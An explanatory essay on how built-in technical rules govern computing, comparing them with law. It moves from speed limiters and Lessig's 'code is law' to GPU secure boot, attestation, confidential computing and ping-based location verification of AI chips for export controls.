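# How technical standards built into chips, cloud services and protocols govern computing, and how they compare with law

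## What does it mean for a technical standard to govern computing?

A driver can break a legal speed limit, and if the police notice, a court may fine the driver afterwards. A speed limiter built into the vehicle prevents the driver from exceeding a set speed in the first place. Computing has both kinds of rule. Legislatures write some into statutes, which courts apply after the event. Engineers build others into chips, cloud services and network protocols (the agreed format and order of messages by which machines communicate), and these take effect while the machine is working. Examples of built-in rules include a phone that runs only software its maker has approved and a cloud service that requires identification to sign up.

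Speed limiters show fairly clearly what changes when a legal rule is built into a machine. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (1992) requires the heaviest lorries to carry a device set so that they cannot exceed 90 km/h. Under a Virginia scheme that began on 1 July 2026, a court can order a reckless driver to install a limiter instead of suspending their licence, according to the Virginia DMV's guide, *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*. The device finds the car's position by satellite, looks up the posted limit for that road and keeps the car from going faster.

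Whoever prevents an act, rather than punishing it afterwards, has to decide the exceptions in advance. A driver who speeds to reach a hospital can explain this to a judge, who may excuse it, but a limiter acts before anyone can hear the explanation, so its designers have to guess which excuses will be good ones. The Council exempted whole classes of vehicle, such as fire engines and army lorries. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that drivers in Virginia can override the device, but only by 5 mph, for 30 seconds, and twice each time the car is started. A limiter's errors also take effect immediately, whereas a driver can dispute a mistaken speeding ticket before paying it. Some drivers have reported that the device placed them on the wrong road, which could hold a car on a 65 mph highway to the 35 mph limit of the street alongside.

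The law still matters once a speed limiter is installed. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* makes tampering with the device a crime, and requires the regulator to approve only devices that minimise opportunities for tampering and record each attempt. The Council demanded more in 1992, when it wrote that limiters serve no purpose without an adequate guarantee "that no fraud is possible". Engineers call a device tamper-proof if interference fails, and tamper-evident if interference leaves a detectable trace. The Council wanted something close to tamper-proof, while Virginia accepts a mixture of the two and can prosecute the tampering that devices record.

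### Three routes to force

A technical standard is a shared specification of how a product, service or connection must behave. A built-in rule is one that a chip, cloud service or protocol applies without a person deciding each case. The two overlap, but a standard for the width of a plug restricts conduct only trivially, and a company can build a rule into its product without sharing the specification. Standards govern computing when products that follow them allow some conduct and prevent other conduct. They gain this force in three ways.

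Formal adoption by a standards body is the most orderly route. Engineers, most of them employed by interested companies, negotiate a text, and a body such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes it. Publication alone binds nobody, but manufacturers are under pressure to comply because a machine that ignores the agreed message format cannot communicate with those that follow it. The disadvantage of staying out grows with every manufacturer that joins. This pressure can also make the negotiations hard, because all the firms may want one standard, but each would prefer the design in which it holds the patents or has a head start.

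Dominance needs no negotiation. If one firm's product is the one that customers already own, other firms must fit their products to its design. Software developers follow Apple's rules for iPhone applications because they want to reach people who own iPhones, whatever they think of the rules. The firm can revise such a standard by itself, overnight if it likes. (A design can also become dominant with no owner pushing it, as the QWERTY keyboard did.)

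A legal mandate makes departure from the standard unlawful. One example is the European requirement for speed limiters in lorries, which a 2002 directive extended to lorries from 3.5 tonnes, according to the European Commission's *Workshop input paper* (2021). But a mandate seldom contains the whole rule. The Virginia legislature listed the properties that a limiter must have, but left a state commission to certify devices and manufacturers to design them. The section of the code that creates the scheme has no provision on overrides, so the 30-second allowance, which matters a good deal to anyone merging onto a highway, must have come from the commission or the manufacturers.

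### Reidenberg and Lessig on code as regulation

The idea that design regulates conduct is much older than computing, but two American law professors gave it its present form in the late 1990s. Reidenberg (1998) argued in *Lex Informatica* that the Internet already had rules and that technologists were making them. He wrote, "Technological capabilities and system design choices impose rules on participants." He was responding to the many Internet enthusiasts of the time who held that governments could not regulate life online. The title echoes *lex mercatoria*, the customary law that medieval merchants developed among themselves for cross-border trade.

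Reidenberg studied the rules that determine what information a system collects, passes on or blocks. He found these rules, which include default settings, in network designs and standards and in how operators configure their systems. He argued that policymakers should understand, consciously recognise and encourage this body of rules. Kaminski (2023) concludes from his article that people working in institutions outside the legal system create a regulatory force of their own, and that anyone who designs law for technology has to engage with them. She adds that Reidenberg expected law to arise online inevitably, out of human practices and needs, rather than wither there.

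Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous with the slogan "code is law", in a book of 1999 that he later revised. Grimmelmann (2005), a legal scholar who examined the theory, names Reidenberg as the slogan's most important intellectual precursor. By "code" Lessig (2006), in *Code version 2.0*, means the instructions in the software and hardware that make the online world what it is. He treats it as one of four constraints on what a person does:

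- Law threatens punishment.
- Social norms threaten the disapproval of a community.
- The market sets a price.
- Architecture, meaning the way things are built, imposes a physical burden. Online, code is the architecture.

His example is smoking. The law forbids sales to young people, custom expects a passenger to ask before lighting up in someone else's car, cigarettes cost money, and people can smoke strong-smelling cigarettes in fewer places. These four constraints add up, so changing any one changes the total.

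Law also works through social norms, markets and architecture. A government that wants drivers to wear seatbelts can fine those who don't, fund a campaign to stigmatise them, subsidise insurance for those who do, or require an ignition that stays locked until the belt is fastened. Lessig uses car radio theft to compare the costs of different methods. A legislature could threaten thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could lock each radio electronically to one car, making it worthless if stolen. The lock may well be cheaper, and it is certainly less barbaric. Lessig points out that an efficient measure is not always just. Life imprisonment would be very effective at deterring parking offences, but it would be unjust.

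In an appendix, Lessig sets out three ways in which architecture differs from the other constraints, and these matter more for computing than the slogan does. The first is that architecture executes itself. A lock needs nobody to enforce it once it is in place, whereas laws need police, prosecutors and courts. Lessig's example is the launch of nuclear missiles. In the original American design, crews in the silos had to carry out the order, under threat of court-martial, and tests showed that they did not do so reliably. Wiring every missile to one button would remove that weakness, but also any protection that came from a soldier's chance to refuse.

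The constraints also differ in timing. Architecture and the market constrain people before they act, while law and norms let them act first and penalize them afterwards. This describes the constraints from the outside. Someone who has internalized the tax laws feels constrained by them before filling in the form, so law is preventive for that person too. The contrast between limit and limiter is sharpest for people who have not internalized the law or who have decided to resist it.

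Finally, architecture works on people who are unaware of it. A lock stops a thief who does not recognise it as a lock, but the threat of legal punishment does not change what people do if they have never heard of the offence.

Lessig argues that we learn something by ignoring the difference between code and law for a while. He concedes to his critics that the difference exists, since a statute is recognisably a deliberate choice reflecting a society's values, and code may or may not be. Taken that way, his slogan is hard to dispute, and the serious disagreements are about what follows from it. A business executive wrote to a magazine that Lessig had overlooked the real distinction, that software companies do not carry guns and badges. This objection is strong where customers can go elsewhere, but much weaker where every available product follows the same standard. Mayer-Schonberger (2008),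 in *Demystifying Lessig*, objects that Lessig relies too heavily on the market, and so treats social problems as a set of individual choices judged by their outcome, when the process by which a society decides also matters. The lawyer Lee Tien worries about governments that regulate through the design of technology. People work out norms such as privacy by living with a new technology and arguing about it, so a government that fixes the design beforehand can distort a norm before it has formed.

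Reidenberg mostly saw technical standards as a tool that policymakers had neglected. Lessig also saw them as a tool, but he feared that governments and companies would use them too effectively.

### What a built-in rule does to an act

A built-in rule can make an act impossible, make it visible, or make it harder than the default. These effects are easy to confuse, and a rule that achieves one of them well may not achieve the others at all.

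A lorry's speed limiter makes an act impossible, as does a chip that will not start with unapproved software. But almost nothing in computing is impossible in the way that travelling faster than light is. Most restrictions can be bypassed, as a lock can be picked, so it is useful to ask what that would take and who has the means.

Virginia's device also makes acts visible. It keeps an electronic log and must be able to deliver the data to the state commission within 24 hours. Attestation, a signed statement from a device about its identity and the software it is running, does the same in computing. Making an act visible does not prevent it, so this enforces a rule only if someone reads the record and can respond.

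Drivers can cross a speed bump at full speed if they accept the jolt, but most slow down. The equivalent in software is often a default, the setting that applies if the user does nothing. If a browser blocks tracking by default, few users will find the menu and turn the protection off. Rules of this type can shape the conduct of millions of people who have no strong view, but they barely hinder anyone who does.

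### Keys, signatures, hashes, firmware and FLOP

Most built-in rules in computing depend on a few tools from cryptography. A *key* is a number that lets its holder perform an operation that others cannot. A *digital signature* uses two related keys. The signer produces the signature with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check it with the public key, which is available to all.

In a toy version of RSA, a common signing method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the signer raises it to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves the original number, 4. A forger would need the private key, which is easy to find here because 33 is 3 times 11 and the key follows from those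 factors. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, and their security rests on the difficulty of factoring them.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a number 256 binary digits long, and changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different number. Designers choose functions that make it impractical to find two files with the same hash, so a signer can sign the hash instead of the whole file.

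*Firmware* is the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware. It runs before anything the owner installs, which makes it a natural place to put a rule. The manufacturer computes the hash of the firmware and signs it with a private key. At start-up, the device computes the hash again, uses the public key it holds to check the signature, and halts if the signature does not match the hash. A valid signature shows only that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file, which may still be faulty or contain a bad rule. Whoever has the private key, including a thief who has copied it, in effect controls what the device will run.

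The last term, *FLOP*, means one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. People who write rules for AI use it to count the computation that goes into training a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text in the training data). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about two weeks on ten thousand chips that each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. FLOP measures the amount of computation and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, so a rule that limits one does not automatically limit the other.

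### Enforceability and transparency

Two tests allow a comparison between built-in rules and legal ones.

*Enforceability* is how reliably the rule shapes conduct, including conduct by people who resist it. Nearly any rule will look effective among people who had no wish to break it, so enforceability depends mainly on how the rule affects those who resist, and their skill and money matter as much as their number. This can be hard to measure, as the Virginia example again shows. About 100 drivers had the device by November 2026, and Hurd reports one who got into trouble for interfering with it. That figure cannot include anyone who interfered without leaving a trace. The device also cannot stop an enrolled driver from borrowing a friend's car. The statute forbids that, but the ban can only be enforced in the ordinary way, after the fact.

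*Transparency* is whether the people bound by a rule can find out what it is, why it exists and who made it, and can contest it. Lawmakers have some reason to be open, since people can't follow a law they don't know about. Architecture works equally well on people who don't know about it, so its designers have no such reason. Lessig gives the example of racial segregation in American housing. Until 1948 many property deeds openly barred sales to Black buyers. After the Supreme Court struck those clauses down, local governments kept neighbourhoods apart with zoning, railway tracks and highways that had no easy crossings. Unlike the deeds, the highways gave no sign of their purpose, so the segregation that followed looked like the residents' own choice.

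Built-in rules can be visible, as a speed bump is. For computing, Lessig mainly distinguishes open code, whose workings a knowledgeable person can inspect, from closed code, whose workings outsiders can only guess at or painstakingly reconstruct. Openness covers only the first item in the definition. Someone who can read every line of a program may still not know why a rule is there or where to complain about it. The Virginia limiter does well on most of the list, because the statute is public, the commission publishes the devices it has certified, and each device carries a label warning of the penalty for tampering. It does worse on contestability. Vendors must run a free 24-hour telephone line, but the statute sets out no procedure for a driver whose device identifies the wrong road.

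## How can a chip enforce a rule or prove what it is running?

A chip can enforce a rule by running only software that carries an approved signature. It can also produce signed evidence of the software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can decide whether to trust it. Phones and laptops have had both features for years. AI accelerators, the processors that data centres use to train and run AI models, now have them too, and most proposals for building rules into AI chips build on these features.

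NVIDIA's H100 accelerator is a good example, although NVIDIA has published only overviews of its security design. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of the rest by intercepting traffic between the chip and its driver (the software a computer uses to control it) and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. Outsiders still don't know some details, such as exactly how the work of attestation is divided inside the chip, because an NVIDIA talk and the patents assign it to different processors.

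### A secret key from the factory

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses on each chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one small processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for each chip, signed with a private key that NVIDIA holds. The certificate states that the public key matching the chip's secret key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that most accelerators are). The fused key and the chip's unalterable start-up code form its *root of trust*, which every later security check depends on.

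A chip proves that NVIDIA made it by signing with this key. The signature doesn't show who owns the chip, where it is or what it is running. It also proves nothing if the key has leaked, since anyone with a copy of the key could imitate the chip.

Chipmakers often design their own roots of trust and keep the details private. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed an open alternative called Caliptra. The Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, publishes Caliptra's specification, and any firm can build the design into its own processors. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that engineers who want a dedicated processor for enforcing AI rules recommend Caliptra or a similar design, OpenTitan, so that the public can audit the logic. An open design does not show whether a particular finished chip follows it.

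### Secure boot

*Secure boot* checks the signature on one layer of firmware after another. In the H100, a small controller called the Foundation Security Processor starts first. Its permanent boot code checks the signature on the controller's firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip also checks it. The driver then supplies the first piece of firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the GPU, along with that firmware's hash, public key and signature. If the signature is valid, this piece runs and checks the main program that follows. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset.

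A successful start therefore shows that every layer carries NVIDIA's signature. But an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so NVIDIA lists attempts to bring back old software among the attacks its design should resist.

NVIDIA holds the signing key for the H100's firmware, so it decides what firmware the chip may run. Neither the chip's owner nor a government can substitute their own, so a government that wanted to add a rule would have to persuade or compel NVIDIA to sign firmware that contains it. The rule could then reach chips already in use, because NVIDIA usually distributes the management firmware with its driver updates. Some owners might avoid the rule by keeping an old driver.

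Caliptra's specification lets an owner require their own signature, as well as the manufacturer's, on the firmware of the root of trust. The owner can then veto the manufacturer's updates, but still cannot run firmware that the manufacturer has not signed.

How much the key holder controls also depends on which software the signature checks cover. On an iPhone they extend to applications, so Apple can decide which programs people install. On an H100 they cover only the firmware, so customers can run any program on top of it, and secure boot does not check whether that program is a weather model or a chatbot.

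### Measurement

Secure boot blocks unapproved firmware. In *measurement*, a device computes a hash of each component as it loads and stores the hash as a record of what loaded.

The best-known standard for this is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern PCs. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the specification. At each stage of start-up, the running software hashes the next component and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM hashes this together with the value already in a register and stores the result in the same register. Software can update the register this way but cannot set it to a chosen value.

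In a toy version, the register starts at 0. Each step multiplies it by 10, adds the new measurement, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Measurements of 5, 8 and 3 take the register to 5, then 58, then 1. If someone swaps the second component for one that measures 9, the register ends at 11. Loading the original components in the order 5, 3, 8 gives 53. One short number can represent a whole start-up sequence. Real TPMs use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different sequence that gives the same result.

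The Trusted Computing Group publishes DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, for small devices that may have no room for a TPM. At start-up, the device puts its fused secret and the hash of its first replaceable firmware through a one-way function, then derives keys from the output. Altered firmware produces different keys, so it cannot sign as the original. The H100 similarly derives an *attestation key* from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and certifies that key with its fused key.

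Measurements record what a device loaded, but are little evidence of what happened next. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program can take control of it without changing the hash taken at start-up. A hash is also meaningless to anyone without a list of expected hashes to compare it with.

### A random challenge and a signed reply

To learn what a distant chip has loaded, a verifier has to ask it. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) sets the format of the messages. Its publisher is DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computer hardware. On an H100, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

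1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that links the chip's attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and asks an online NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks for signed measurements.
3. The GPU returns a report containing 64 measurement records and signs it with the attestation key. The signature also covers the random number.
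4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the firmware and driver. One mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.

The random number stops an operator from recording a good report, installing different firmware and then sending the old report to anyone who asks. SPDM's random numbers are 256 bits long, so the chance that one will ever repeat is negligible.

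A valid reply shows that a genuine chip had loaded the listed firmware by the time it answered. It does not guarantee what the chip will run afterwards, though the verifier can ask again. It also does not show where the chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. Checking the location requires a separate method based on the timing of replies. The GPU's report covers firmware and configuration, so it does not identify the model a customer is training.

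The IETF published a general architecture for such exchanges, RFC 9334, in 2023. In it, an *attester* produces evidence, a *verifier* assesses it, and a *relying party* decides what to do with the result. The architecture also defines roles for the party that vouches for the device and the party that supplies the reference values. On the H100, NVIDIA fills both of these roles and also runs the revocation service. A customer can check a chip against NVIDIA's account of it but has almost no independent way to verify that account.

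*EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI that follows this architecture, states that the relying party is free to judge whether the attester is trustworthy. Attestation can therefore enforce a rule only if the relying party can withhold something the attester needs. In NVIDIA's reference design for companies that run their AI models on other people's machines, the model arrives encrypted, and its developer releases the key only after a successful attestation. A regulator would need comparable leverage, such as a permit or the threat of a fine.

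### Trusted execution environments

Secure boot and attestation establish what a chip is running, but they do not hide the work from the machine's operator. That protection comes from a *trusted execution environment*, an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or change by ordinary means.

Cloud computing created demand for hardware that protects data from the server's operator. A hospital that rents a server, for example, normally has to trust the cloud company, whose administrators could read the server's memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, both features of ordinary processors, run the hospital's work in a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software never has.

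NVIDIA extended the arrangement to GPUs with the H100 and calls it confidential computing. The GPU has to work with an Intel or AMD processor that has the features above. The two chips agree on secret keys through SPDM, then encrypt the data they exchange, because it passes through parts of the system that the host controls. Data in the GPU's own memory stays unencrypted while the GPU works on it, but a hardware firewall blocks the host from accessing it.

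Gu and colleagues tested that firewall by reading the entire 16-megabyte range of control addresses that a host can see. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 addresses, about 0.02%, still returned data, and NVIDIA has not documented what they all do. They also found that the chip encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the accompanying information readable, such as each command's position in the queue. A hostile host could alter some of this information to reorder, repeat or skip commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting this information too.

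A trusted execution environment could in principle let an AI developer prove a claim to a regulator without revealing the model. The regulator would approve a program, perhaps one that counts the computation in a training run, and attestation would show that this program was running. Ansari judges that this still needs research, and cites an earlier assessment that nobody could yet verify a workload's details this way without seeing the customer's code or data.

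### From one GPU to a rack

At first, confidential computing on the H100 covered one GPU at a time, which was a serious limit because developers train large models on many GPUs that constantly exchange data. By April 2026, NVIDIA had removed this limit within a single server and had announced protection for a whole rack. Ansari, relying on an earlier source, still described the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation that month.

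| System | GPUs covered together | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100, first release | 1 | Not in use |
| H100, later eight-GPU mode | 8 | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell servers | Up to 8 | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, in one rack | Encrypted |

In the H100's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA left the links between GPUs unencrypted to improve performance, and extended attestation to the switches that connect them. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran two customers' confidential workloads side by side on a server with eight Blackwell B300s. Each customer had two GPUs and could see only those. NVIDIA states that in Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the protection extends across the full rack, and VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

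Yin and Wang also found that a B300 customer can attest each GPU but cannot verify which version of the Fabric Manager, the host program that sets up the switches between the GPUs, is running. Nor can the customer verify where the switches may send traffic. This matters for governance as well as privacy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that knowing which accelerators are connected would help inspectors check a developer's claims about a training run. On the B300, that knowledge still depends partly on unverified information from the host.

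Even a rack is small compared with a frontier AI cluster, which O'Gara and colleagues say typically has more than 100,000 H100s. About 1,400 of the new racks would hold 100,000 GPUs. An inspector could attest each rack separately, but would also need to know how the racks were connected and whether the developer had disclosed them all. The available performance studies do not measure encrypted traffic between servers either.

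Those studies do indicate how much confidential computing slows a single server. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured eight B200s with confidential computing on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed when running a finished model and 10–13% when training one. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% when running models on B300s, but in one test changing a single software setting recovered 57% of the loss. All four authors work for companies in the confidential computing business, so they have an interest in showing that the slowdown is manageable. They agree that the arithmetic hardly slows down and that the loss comes from moving data. Training on many GPUs moves a lot of data, and Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training loss to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Rules for frontier AI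 would mostly concern training, so the training loss is the relevant figure.

### When the chip's owner is the adversary

These features were developed for customers who did not trust their cloud host. Confidential computing is meant to withstand a host with full control of the software, and that host usually owns the chips. A rule about AI chips also has to hold against the chip's owner, and often against the customer as well. But confidential computing relies on the customer to turn it on, check the attestation and stop if something is wrong, and a developer that is evading a rule has no reason to do any of this.

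An administrator can also switch off confidential computing, and the change takes effect at the next reset. The GPU still computes as before, and runs slightly faster. A regulator that required attestation would notice the missing report, but only if it knew the chip existed.

Rules are also harder to enforce on a company that runs its own hardware. NVIDIA's documentation describes one form of confidential computing for AI laboratories with dedicated machines. It shuts out the owner of the infrastructure but trusts the laboratory's own software and administrators. That is sensible for protecting the laboratory's secrets, but not for checking the laboratory, because the people it trusts are the ones being checked. Gu and colleagues note that the confidential virtual machine has full power to configure the GPU, so whoever controls that virtual machine can undermine the protection. A regulator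 would have to approve the software inside it, or put the rule in a layer that the laboratory cannot change.

Some computers already enforce built-in rules against their owners. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites video games that use the TPM in a player's own computer to prevent cheating. It cautions that commercial features of this kind are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A state that wants to train a forbidden model could spend far more than a cheating gamer and employ a laboratory full of specialists.

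Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated widely used trusted execution environments. AMD and Intel have responded that they do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA promises more. In its white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic" physical attacks in the threat model, meaning devices attached to the connections between chips or to the memory bus, and exclude "sophisticated" ones. But they leave the protection of the computer's main memory to the processor makers, so NVIDIA's protection there can be no stronger than what AMD and Intel provide.

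The white paper does not define "sophisticated". Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to reach its internal connections, which is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Excluding such attacks is reasonable for a cloud customer, since few hosts would ruin expensive hardware to read one customer's data, but a government with thousands of chips could sacrifice some. Because each chip has its own fused key, extracting one would not expose the others. NVIDIA could also revoke a compromised chip's certificate, but only after the attack was discovered.

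O'Gara and colleagues conclude that governance features will need protection against attackers up to and possibly including states. Ansari considers the gap between commercial attestation and this standard substantial but narrowing, and argues for the more modest goal of making chips tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use to reveal interference. That seems more achievable, but it works only where inspectors can visit the chips and someone is prepared to act on a broken seal. Without inspection, a signed report is fairly good evidence about a chip in a cooperative cloud company's data centre, but much weaker evidence about one in a hostile state's building.

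## Can a chip's location be verified?

A chip can sign a report of its identity and firmware, but the report does not show where the chip is. This matters to the United States because it restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. In one case that Bloomberg reported, smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia over six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

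The leading proposal for tracking chips is *ping-based location verification*, which bounds a chip's distance from a trusted server by timing a signed reply. (A ping is a short message that one machine sends another to see how quickly it answers.)

### Timing a signed reply

The trusted server, called a landmark, stands in a known place. A check runs like this:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
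2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.
4. If the signature is valid, the landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

If the landmark and the chip are a distance *d* apart and the signal travels at speed *v*, the round trip takes 2*d*/*v*. The measured time *t* also includes the time the chip takes to sign and any time the message waits in routers, so *t* is at least 2*d*/*v*. The chip can therefore be no farther from the landmark than *vt*/2.

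Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip whose reply reaches a landmark after 10 ms is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km of it. A smuggler might use a radio link instead, and radio can approach the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. Allowing for this raises the maximum distance to 1,500 km, which holds for every signal because none can travel faster than light in a vacuum.

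The operator can delay the reply but cannot send it early, because the signature depends on a random number that the chip must first receive. A chip 200 km from the landmark could answer in little more than 2 ms over fibre. If its operator holds the reply for another 8 ms, the upper bound on its distance grows to 1,000 km, which is still correct but less informative. A chip 3,000 km away needs at least 20 ms even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so no software can make it appear nearby. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a distant chip or from a near one on a congested network.

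This method assumes that the chip itself produced the signature. If a smuggler copies the key to an ordinary computer and leaves that computer at the permitted site, the landmark will measure the distance to the computer while the chip is used elsewhere. Each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to extract one from every chip moved. The landmarks must also be trustworthy. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that an adversary who takes over a landmark can falsify the times directly.

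### From a distance to a border

To comply with export controls, a chip's owner usually has to show only that the chip is not in a forbidden country, rather than exactly where it is. A landmark near the permitted data centre can establish this if the chip's reply arrives sooner than any reply could from across the border. Brass and Aarne made the early case for this method in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in 2024. They treat smuggling as a separate and easier problem than finding a chip that could be anywhere. The table applies the formula to three pairs of cities, using the paper's approximate distances.

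| Landmark in | City to rule out | Distance | Reply needed in under (fibre speed) | Reply needed in under (vacuum speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |

A chip close to the landmark could meet these times over a direct cable if it signed quickly. But internet traffic seldom takes a direct route. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. In experiments with real timings, they found that more than half of the chips that were in the right place might fail the vacuum limit because they could not answer quickly enough.

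A verifier can reduce these failures by learning how fast traffic usually moves in a region and using that speed to convert times into distances. O'Gara and colleagues describe algorithms that combine such estimates from several landmarks to find a chip's most likely position. This improves accuracy for honest owners but gives up the guarantee that strict bounds provide. If traffic in a region normally advances only 100 km per millisecond, the verifier would place a chip with a 10 ms round-trip time about 500 km away. A smuggler's chip on a straight private cable could reply just as quickly from 1,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that *dark fibre*, installed cable that carries no public traffic, could be used this way. A smuggler could also shift the estimated position by delaying the replies to some landmarks and not others. With strict bounds, a delay enlarges the area in which the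 chip might be, but the chip always remains inside it.

The rule's designer has to choose between failing many chips whose reported location is true and passing some whose reported location is false. Adding landmarks helps with both problems, because signals then travel shorter distances to the correctly reported chips. But more landmarks cost more, and each one is another server to protect.

### Why the least precise method has the most support

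GPS can locate a receiver to within about 3 to 100 metres, whereas Brass and Aarne put the accuracy of pings at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. They still prefer pings because GPS is easy to fake. Ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted, and one group of researchers built a device to forge them for about $200. The signals also may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Methods that infer location from nearby networks or an internet address can also be fooled, and one researcher fooled such a system for less than $120.

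Brass and Aarne estimated that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, because it would need only software on the chips and a network of landmarks. They expected it to deter most smugglers, but not a technically advanced state. Ansari also considers the software version feasible in the near term, but says a version in tamper-resistant hardware still needs research. Avellar and Grunewald, in a later paper also published by IAPS, estimated higher costs of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. These costs are still small compared with the large chipmakers' profits.

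The most thorough comparison comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published *Tracking AI Chips* in 2026. Feldgoise summarised the study in an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. It covers five categories of method:

- physical inspections, in which an inspector visits the chips
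- mail-in inspections, in which the owner sends chips to the inspector
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings

The researchers judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The rest failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. They recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

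To compare the two methods that passed, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

Because the result holds in all 10 million scenarios, it probably does not depend on the particular numbers the researchers chose. It may still depend on assumptions that every scenario shares, and a smuggler's response to being tracked is hard to model. Measuring detections per dollar also favours pings, because once the software and landmarks are in place, checking one more chip costs almost nothing, whereas an inspector has to travel to every site. The simulations support using pings for routine checks, but they are less informative about a well-funded smuggler who has prepared for pings. The CSET researchers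 want physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

They also concede that pings have serious limitations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays several of them. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. At fibre speed, a timing error of a third of a millisecond shifts the distance bound by that much. A ping cannot show who is using the chip, and a well-resourced adversary might make a smuggled chip appear to be in a permitted place. Feldgoise adds that the extra cost would deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

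Inspections also have weaknesses. BIS is so short of resources that cracking down on smuggling has proved almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker. It alleges that the smugglers shipped real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. A signed ping would have exposed the replicas because they have no key to sign with. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors do a similar check in person by switching on a chip and requesting cryptographic proof of its identity.

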